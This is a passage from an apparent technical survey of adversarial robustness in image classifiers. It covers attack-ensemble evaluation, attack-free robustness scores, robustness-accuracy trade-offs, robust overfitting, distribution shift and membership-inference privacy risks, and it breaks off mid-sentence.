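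For model A in the ten-input example, that area is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the pool finds the exact distances, the frontier's area is 5.9, which is 2.2 smaller. Suppose an attack reports a distance of 5 instead of 2 for input 2 and 6 instead of 3 for input 3, and is otherwise exact. Its area is 6.5, which is 1.6 smaller than 8.1, so its index is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%.

An index of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If masked gradients make every attack in the pool ineffective, an attack can score 100% even though the distances it finds are far from the true ones. Results also depend on the implementation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors.

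### Building an ensemble within a budget

Scionis and colleagues use the index to choose the attacks in their ensembles. They let each run use up to 1,000 queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and, at each step, either adds one or gives more queries to one already chosen, whichever raises the average index most per extra query. An attack that adds 0.6 points for 300 queries therefore comes before one that adds 1 point for 1,000. The procedure stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, or when nothing improves the index. It is fast but may miss the best combination. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but for one fixed budget instead of a whole curve.

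Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table gives the number of held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | By index, over the whole curve | By robust accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

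The $\ell_2$ result is the most convincing because the ensemble beats AutoAttack both at the standard budget and over the whole curve. On one ImageNet model at the standard $\ell_2$ budget, AutoAttack left 20.3% of predictions correct and the ensemble left 15.5%. The ensemble's $\ell_\infty$ advantage over the whole curve is less certain. AutoAttack's curve joins its results at ten budgets with straight lines, and most of the $\ell_\infty$ differences are a few tenths of a point, small enough for this approximation to matter.

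The new ensembles also contain only gradient-based white-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles do not faithfully test defences that mask gradients or contain steps without gradients. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes one attack that can expose such a defence. The new ensembles give tighter estimates for models whose gradients are known to be usable, but they cannot show that a model's gradients are usable.

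### Scores that need no attack

CLEVER, a score introduced in 2018, doesn't rely on attacks that might fail. It estimates the distance to the nearest error from how fast the model's output can change. It measures gradients at many random points around an input, uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the steepest slope nearby, and divides the margin by that slope. LipNeXt's certificates use the same calculation, but with a proven limit on the slope instead of an estimate. CLEVER's inventors validated the scores themselves by comparing them with the perturbation sizes that existing attacks needed, so the validation still depended on attacks.

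*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018), an outside critique, makes the broad objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". It also applies a staircase like the one above. Rounding inputs to 8 bits hardly affects a model, but it makes every sampled gradient zero, so CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory excludes sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp meets the theory's conditions and causes the same failure. If the ramps for a single input value cover a millionth of its range, 1,000 random samples miss all of them 99.9% of the time.

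CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they use logits, which avoids the flatness softmax can cause, and sample widely enough that some points will probably fall outside a small flat region. They accept that layers without gradients remain a concern. An evaluator who knows about such a layer can work around it, but as Goodfellow notes, CLEVER gives no warning when its estimate is wrong.

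GREAT Score uses no gradients. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, create images with a generative model, run the classifier once on each, and average

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\big(p_y - \max_{c \neq y} p_c,\; 0\big)$$

where the $p$ values are the classifier's outputs, scaled to between 0 and 1. They report that this is about 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, and they present the average as a certified lower limit on the mean $\ell_2$ distance for the generated images.

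That guarantee cannot hold for every classifier. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the label changes at 0.5, the nearest error is never more than 0.5 away, yet a classifier that is right and fully confident on both sides scores 1.25. The score measures confidence, which can rise without the boundary moving. Li and colleagues' optional calibration step changes only how logits become outputs, but it raises the score of one of Gowal and colleagues' networks from 0.124 to 1.116.

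The score's inventors checked it against attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 models. Calibration raised its rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.90, and with AutoAttack's results on the same generated images from 0.37 to 0.69. Calibration uses the setting that best matches the ranking from Carlini and Wagner's attack on these same models, so the higher figures depend on an attack and do not show how well the setting would work for new models. Other researchers produced the RobustBench scores, but the inventors ran the comparison themselves.

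*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes the neuron cover change rate, which measures how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when small random noise is added to an image. A network with a smaller change counts as more robust. The paper validated the score on three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. In each set, one network had ordinary training and two had adversarial training. The score separated the ordinary network from the other two, but almost any measure would do that. The two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 47.19% and 47.32% under PGD, which are too close to test whether the score can rank robust models.

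The inventors ran this check too, and it also relied on an attack. The measure has a further weakness in ReLU networks, where halving one layer's outputs and doubling the next layer's weights can change the score without changing any prediction.

### Comparisons that survive better attacks

More searching can only lower a model's measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues can use less computation when they compare a new model with an established one. They attack the new model with 4,000 queries and the established one with 12,000, and reject the new model if its curve is already lower everywhere. In their example, a network from Maini and colleagues has 36.0% accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 queries, while a network from Gowal and colleagues has 66.7% after 12,000.

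This does not prove that the rejected model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper limit, which an attack outside the ensemble might lower. Proving that one model is more robust than another requires a lower limit on the better model's accuracy, which only a certificate can provide. The student network from Melis and colleagues is provably correct on 35.84% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, while attacks have reduced the network from Xiao and colleagues to 7.40% at about the same budget, so no future attack can reverse their order. A successful attack also permanently refutes any claim that the defence has higher accuracy under the same threat model.

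When both models have been tested only with attacks, their ranking is provisional, and its reliability depends on the kind of model. Years of stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. A 30-point gap between two adversarially trained networks with usable gradients is therefore unlikely to reverse. A one-point gap might reverse, and with the 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used, a gap that small can arise from the random choice of images. For a defence that relies on rounding or randomness, even a 50-point lead is weak evidence until someone has tested it with an attack designed for that defence.

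## Whether robustness helps or hurts generalisation

Generalisation is how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data. Researchers disagree about whether robustness helps or hurts it, partly because they ask different questions. Some ask whether training for robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered test images. Others ask whether a model that is robust on its training images is also robust on new ones, or whether a robustness measure can predict how well a model will do on new data. These questions have different answers, some of which depend on how robustness is measured.

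### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A trade-off is unavoidable if the budget is large enough to change an image's true class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that one can also arise with very small budgets. They invented a data set in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

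$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

With $p = 0.95$, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging all $d$ of them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

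An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature so that they have the same distribution as in the other class. With 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1, that budget is only 0.06. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ against this attacker. In unaltered data, the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and the weak features contradict it on those inputs. A classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, 95% of inputs show the same contradiction, but there the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so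 its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern in 18 ImageNet networks. The more accurate networks had errors closer to their inputs. On a fitted curve, the $\ell_\infty$ distance falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Robust accuracy at the usual budgets would probably not have shown this trend, because conventionally trained networks all score close to zero at those budgets.

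Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real classes don't overlap the way classes in the invented data do. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label in four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

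| Data set | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

They left out a few duplicate or very noisy images from the last two data sets. The distance for CIFAR-10 is smaller than the 0.27 that Risse and colleagues found, but both distances are well over twice the budget.

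If any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to $r$. An image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, so after a change smaller than $r$ it is still closest to its own class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

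Yang and colleagues' theorem establishes that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 images. The classifier uses the distance to every possible image of a class, whereas a trainer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. Their position is compatible with that of Tsipras and colleagues, who had also allowed that such a classifier might exist for a given benchmark. Tsipras and colleagues argued that networks might still get their accuracy from fragile features, and lose some of it when training makes those features unusable.

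The CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the lost accuracy is mostly a failure to generalise. TRADES here uses the heaviest penalty they tried. Dropout, a standard technique, switches off random parts of a network during training. The attack is ten-step PGD. The last column is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, in percentage points.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Test images under attack | Robust generalisation gap |
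|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% | 42.7 |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 26.5 |

The adversarially trained network classifies almost every unaltered training image correctly, so its lower accuracy appears only on new images. Dropout helped TRADES. In plain adversarial training, it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy but lowered robust accuracy from 43.5% to 43.1%.

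If poor generalisation is the cause, more training data should reduce the loss of accuracy, and it has. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists a WideResNet-28-10 by Wang, Pang and colleagues, trained with millions of synthetic images, at 92.4% accuracy without attack and 67.3% under attack. The original TRADES network, which is slightly larger, scores 84.9% and 52.6%.

A conventionally trained network with the same architecture as the newer one reaches about 94.8%, so the remaining gap in accuracy looks like little more than 2 points. This comparison favours robust training, because the conventional network was not trained on the synthetic images. The most robust models are still at least 4.6 points less accurate than the median conventionally trained model.

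Whether robustness helps or hurts generalisation also depends on how robustness is defined. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) separates the stability of predictions under noise from their correctness under noise. These differ because a wrong prediction may stay the same under noise, or change and become right by accident. Suppose a two-class model keeps 40% of its right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones under noise. If its ordinary accuracy is 90%, its accuracy under noise is 42%, since $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. Raising its ordinary accuracy to 99% without changing its stability lowers its accuracy under noise to about 40%.

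### How much data robustness needs

In 2018, the best CIFAR-10 network under attack had a robust accuracy of about 47% on test images but nearly 100% on training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether the data set was simply too small. They studied two classes with Gaussian noise:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

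Here $\theta$ is the centre of one class, $-\theta$ is the centre of the other, $d$ is the number of input values and $c$ is a constant. A single training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. For a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, however, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c_1}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c_2$$

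where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, robust learning therefore needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as always giving the same answer.

The extra examples are needed because an attacker can exploit errors in the learned weights that would otherwise cancel out. With 10,000 input values, a class centre with entries of 1 or −1, noise of $\sigma = 4$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a classifier learned from one example gives the correct class an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,700. It is therefore almost always right on unaltered inputs. But each weight is 1 or −1 plus an error of about 4, and the attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the errors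 add up. That reduction is about 16,000, which is more than the average score. Averaging 16 examples cuts the error in each weight to about 1, and the attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,800.

With $n$ examples, the error in each weight is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker wins unless $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is below roughly 1. So $n$ must grow with $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ when $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. For budgets below about $\tfrac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough.

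The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data and model. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second data set in which every input value is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, this time roughly in proportion to $d$. But a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 according to its sign removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on them. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off at a smaller training set size than robust accuracy did, which is consistent with the theory.

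Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, used a similar Gaussian model to test whether more data narrows the gap in loss on unaltered inputs between robust and ordinary training. If the budget is larger than the distance of the class centres from zero along every feature, the gap keeps growing towards a limit as data is added. The ordinary classifier uses the useful features more reliably, while the robust one learns to ignore them. With a smaller budget, the gap first grows and eventually shrinks to zero. For $\sigma = 2$, a class centre at 1 and a budget of 0.9, it grows until there are at least 18 examples.

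Synthetic data improved the ordinary accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks, contrary to the pessimistic case. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) gives a reason not to rely too much on Gaussian models. Hayes trained a linear classifier on one-dimensional Gaussian data with a budget 20 times the distance of the class centres from zero, large enough to make nearly all the training examples look mislabelled. The classifier still reached 84.06% accuracy, against a best possible 84.13%, whereas CIFAR-10 networks do not learn under such conditions.

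More realistic evidence also points to a shortage of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that robust classifiers exist but that researchers struggle to train ones that generalise. It measures certified accuracy, so weak attacks can't have inflated its results. For images, the Wasserstein limits described earlier are too loose to show how much data would be enough.

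### Robust overfitting

Networks trained in the ordinary way can usually keep training long after they fit every training image without getting worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on new images, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images jumped when they first reduced the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) after 100 passes through the data. It then fell for most of the remaining training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

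| Data set | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 56.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while the inventors of TRADES had reported 56.6% under a similar attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it dropped to 49.4%. They conclude that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods. A difference between two methods' scores may therefore partly reflect when their inventors stopped training. The best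 scores are slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the stopping point, but this can't explain a fall of 8 points.

Changing the size of the network did not remove the problem, and reducing the learning rate more smoothly only made the decline more gradual. Standard penalties on large weights, and augmentation that blanks out or blends parts of images, did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, but the results varied widely from one training epoch to the next.

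Later methods try to reduce overfitting throughout training. One perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, to favour solutions that tolerate small changes to both. Another penalises differences between the network's predictions on two altered copies of the same image. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, attribute the overfitting to overconfidence. They observed that an overfitted network is very sure of the right label on attacked training images but much less reliable on attacked test images. Their method first adjusts the weights to make the logits on attacked images less spread out, then generates new adversarial examples from the adjusted network and trains on those. They report that it consistently improved robustness and reduced overfitting when combined with several kinds of adversarial training.

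In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that infinitely many networks can fit their attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones, if the classes are well separated, the data are good enough and the perturbation budget is suitable. They also found that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable.

### Noise training and the size of the gap

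In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues found that training on random noise gives smaller generalisation gaps than adversarial training. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with gaps in percentage points. PR stands for probabilistic robustness under uniform noise.

| Training | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Gap in robust accuracy | Gap in PR, radius 0.03 | Gap in PR, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
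| Uniform noise | 0.05% | 0.04 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Tail risk | 33.5% | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 49.5% | 25.0 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| TRADES | 53.2% | 16.1 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 54.1% | 8.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The gap between training and test robust accuracy is little help in judging noise training, because a network that fails on nearly every attacked image in both sets has almost no gap. The tail-risk network's small gap is no more informative. PGD left 33.5% of its predictions correct, but AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to zero, so PGD had failed to find an error-causing perturbation for about a third of the images.

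The gaps in probabilistic robustness between training and test images are more meaningful, but they probably include ordinary mistakes. The adversarially trained network keeps 99.6% of its correct test predictions at a radius of 0.03. If the measure counted only images classified correctly without noise, the gap could be at most 0.4 points, but it is 11.4. Noise training may therefore have a smaller gap mainly because its ordinary accuracy falls less from training to test images. Adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy, has a gap close to those of the noise-based methods and far higher robust accuracy.

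Zhang and colleagues also explain the difference through stability, which measures how much the trained model would change if one training example were replaced. For $n$ examples and $T$ training steps, they bound the gap in loss by

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{2\varphi^2 + n\varphi\phi}{\psi(n-1)}\,T$$

where $\varphi$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ describe how sharply the loss and its gradient can change. The term with $\phi$ comes from the attacker's maximum and does not shrink as $n$ grows, while noise training avoids it. The term increases with the number of steps, which fits robust overfitting. But in their formula it stays positive even at a budget of zero, where adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, so it can't be the whole explanation. Another route to a bound on the gap goes through differential privacy.

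### Predicting the gap from distances

If distances to the decision boundary could predict the generalisation gap, researchers could use training data alone to judge how well a model generalises. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proved that a weak form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. It defines a learning algorithm as robust if a test example similar to a training example has a similar error. This definition does not require the prediction to stay the same under every small change, so a network can generalise well and still have adversarial examples near every image.

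Margins are a more direct test. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) measures how far training points are from the decision boundary, in the input and in the outputs of several layers, and adjusts for the scale of each layer. This measure correlated very strongly with the ordinary generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The whole distribution was more informative than the smallest distance, which supports using a robustness curve rather than accuracy at a single threshold. However, the prediction needed distances at several layers, so a robustness curve for the input alone would not have been enough.

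*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) trained 100 convolutional networks from starting weights of different sizes, so that their test errors varied. The area under each network's margin distribution predicted which networks would do better on new data. The networks differed mainly in their starting weights, so the study doesn't establish that the area can compare networks with different designs.

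Broader tests have been less encouraging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures in 1.6 million ranking tests and found none that was reliable in every setting. Good averages could hide these failures. According to *Position* (2025), minor changes in training can alter many such measures even when performance on new data hardly changes.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, carried out a similar test for the robust generalisation gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, varying eight choices:

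- the architecture, training method and optimiser
- the number of attack steps and the batch size
- whether they used data augmentation, extra data or early stopping

They computed each measure on the training images and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare its ranking of the networks with the ranking by gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They also checked their findings on more than 100 RobustBench models.

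| Measure on training images | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Lead of the correct label's probability, attacked images | 0.79 |
| Cross-entropy, attacked images | −0.78 |
| Difference in outputs caused by the attack | −0.45 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 |
| Path norm, a measure of the weights' size | 0.35 |
| Sharpness of the loss around the final weights | −0.07 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 |

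Networks with larger margins on attacked training images had larger generalisation gaps, the opposite of what work on ordinary training would suggest. This is partly arithmetic, since a network can have a large gap only if it has fitted its attacked training images. Smoother networks also tended to have larger gaps. Flatness, which many researchers had linked to good generalisation, predicted the gap poorly, and some networks with sharper solutions had smaller gaps.

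No measure worked perfectly. When Kim, Park and colleagues varied one training choice at a time, the measures' correlations with the gap often changed by more than their average size. Boundary thickness, useless overall, correlated strongly with the gap among models trained with plain adversarial training. They consider the size of the input gradient the most consistent measure, because it still tracked the gap within a fixed training method and among networks with similar cross-entropy. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) treats the search for a reliable measure as unfinished and proposes a new measure.

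Kim, Park and colleagues infer that pushing margins and smoothness too far can harm robust generalisation. This is true of the gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing, but not necessarily of robust accuracy on new data. A network with 100% robust accuracy in training and 60% in testing has a larger gap than one with 40% and 35%, but it is the better choice. The gap helps in judging how far to trust a training score, but robust accuracy on test images is a better basis for choosing a model.

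### Robustness on shifted data

Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, but the images a model is used on often don't. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that this makes ordinary test accuracy misleading, because a model can score higher by using shortcuts that work only in the original conditions. On this view, the accuracy a model loses by giving up such shortcuts may not be worth keeping.

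Li, Wang and colleagues ran 60,700 evaluations on 706 robust models to test how well adversarial robustness holds when the images or the attacks change. Some evaluations applied the usual attack to images from other collections or to images with added blur, noise, fog or other damage. Others applied six attacks that differed from the one used in training to the original test images. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for both kinds of shift. The next table gives results for six of these models, with their ranks before and after averaging over the two kinds of shift.

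| Network | Original images, usual attack | Shifted images | Other attacks | Rank, original | Rank, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| A WideResNet and a ResNet combined | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 64.7% | 39.6% | 37.0% | 10 | 6 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, WRN-28-10 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
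| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-20 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| Wong and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

For many shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on the shifted ones almost linearly. Li, Wang and colleagues note on the benchmark's website that this trend had already appeared in RobustBench, but only for three shifts and 39 models. The trend has exceptions. The network by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. The network by Pang and colleagues rose 67 places because it held up unusually well against other attacks. Robustness in an $\ell_p$ norm poorly predicted robustness to attacks without a norm budget.

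Extra data, larger networks and data augmentation mostly moved models along the trend without lifting them above it. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore predict that existing methods can't exceed about 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images.

They also conclude that progress brings diminishing returns, because more robust models lose more under a shift. Averaged over both kinds of shift, the first network in the table loses about 30 points of robust accuracy and the last about 18. But the two keep nearly the same share of their robust accuracy, 57% and 58%, so better models generalise worse here only if the loss is counted in points. The first network is also still far more robust after the shift, at 40.1% compared with 25.0%.

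## Whether robustness costs privacy

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. That difference can make them vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tells whether a given record was in a model's training data. This information is sometimes sensitive. If a hospital trains a network on its patients' scans, anyone who learns that a person's scan was used also learns that the person was a patient there.

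### Average accuracy and confident identification

In the standard test, the attacker receives an example that is equally likely to come from the training set (a member) or from elsewhere (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and must say whether the example is a member, which a random guess gets right half the time. The simplest attack calls an example a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, since training lowers the loss on members.

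Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommend scoring such attacks by their true-positive rate (the share of members identified) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members), such as 0.1%. They argue that average accuracy is the wrong score. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reliably reveals whether any particular person is a member.

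The choice of score matters. On a CIFAR-10 network, the simple loss attack had an average accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably identify non-members but not members.

A single threshold fails because some images are easy whether or not the network has seen them. Suppose networks give an ordinary photograph of a horse 99% confidence with or without training on it, but give an odd one 90% with training and 20% without. Confidence of 90% on the odd photograph is strong evidence of membership, while 99% on the ordinary one is no evidence at all. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, therefore judges each example separately. The attacker trains many similar networks, some with the example and some without,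 fits a bell curve to the results of each group, and computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\phi \mid \text{trained without } x)}, \qquad \phi = \log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$$

where $p_y$ is the target network's confidence in the correct label. A high ratio points to membership.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared membership inference attacks on a CIFAR-100 network. A confidence threshold and LiRA had similar average accuracies, 75.6% and 80.3%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold identified 0.08% of members and LiRA identified 25.7%. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that calibrating the threshold to each sample greatly improves membership inference. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), researchers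 now usually score attacks at low false-positive rates.

### Evidence that robust training leaks more

The best-known evidence for a conflict predates this change in scoring. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested three forms of adversarial training and three defences that train networks on provable bounds on the loss. They used CIFAR-10, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and Yale Face, a collection of photographs of 38 people under different lighting. Their attacker applied one confidence threshold to all images, unaltered or after a PGD attack, and they chose the threshold that gave the highest average accuracy.

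These are the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. The price-based method is the one from Sinha and colleagues, adapted to $\ell_\infty$ changes.

| Training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership accuracy, unaltered images | Membership accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
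| Price-based | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| TRADES | 76.1% | 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

Song and colleagues express the risk as the attacker's advantage, which is twice the improvement over guessing. The highest advantage against a robust CIFAR-10 network was 3.5 times the advantage against the ordinary one. On Yale Face, one defence based on provable bounds raised the advantage 4.5-fold. Outside image recognition, adversarial training roughly doubled the advantage on data from phone motion sensors.

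Their explanation is that robust training makes a network give the same answer throughout a region around each training image, so each image has more influence on the trained network. To test this, they retrained CIFAR-10 networks without a few of the images, and confidence on those images changed more for the adversarially trained network. The leak also grew with the training budget. Membership inference accuracy on attacked images was 66.5% for a network trained at 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

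Training images leave a stronger trace only if the network fits them under attack, and the results in the table suggest that this fit matters more than robustness itself. The PGD and TRADES networks are equally robust on test images, but the attacker does much better against the PGD network, which fits its attacked training images more closely. In another experiment, Song and colleagues used attacked versions of only half the training images. Robust accuracy on test images fell by about 3 points, while the best membership accuracy fell by more than 8.

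*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, still describes a broad trade-off between robustness and privacy for both empirical and certified defences. Song and colleagues' results were less uniform. On Fashion-MNIST, the three defences based on provable bounds produced networks with 65% to 78% accuracy under PGD, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. The privacy attack was less accurate against all three, at 52.7% or lower, than against the ordinary network, at 57.1%. These networks fitted their training images poorly, so they leaked little information about them. Their accuracy on unaltered test images was also lower, at 74% to 86% compared with 92%.

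One remedy penalises differences between the network's logits on unaltered and attacked images. On Yale Face, it raised robust accuracy on test images from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered membership accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, though the ordinary network's membership accuracy was still lower, at 55.9%. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

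### Distance to the boundary as a sign of membership

In 2021, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described label-only attacks, which infer whether an example was in the training set from the model's predicted labels, without its confidence scores. The attacker searches for the smallest change to the example that alters its label. The size of that change is the same minimal distance that researchers use to score robustness. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from training examples, so the attacker treats a large distance as a sign of membership. Olivier and Raj cite this work as one reason adversarial examples are a security threat.

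This gives an exact link between the two subjects. If the attacker calls every input with a distance above $t$ a member, the share of members identified is robust accuracy on the training data at budget $t$, and the share of false alarms is robust accuracy on unseen data. With the best threshold, the advantage is

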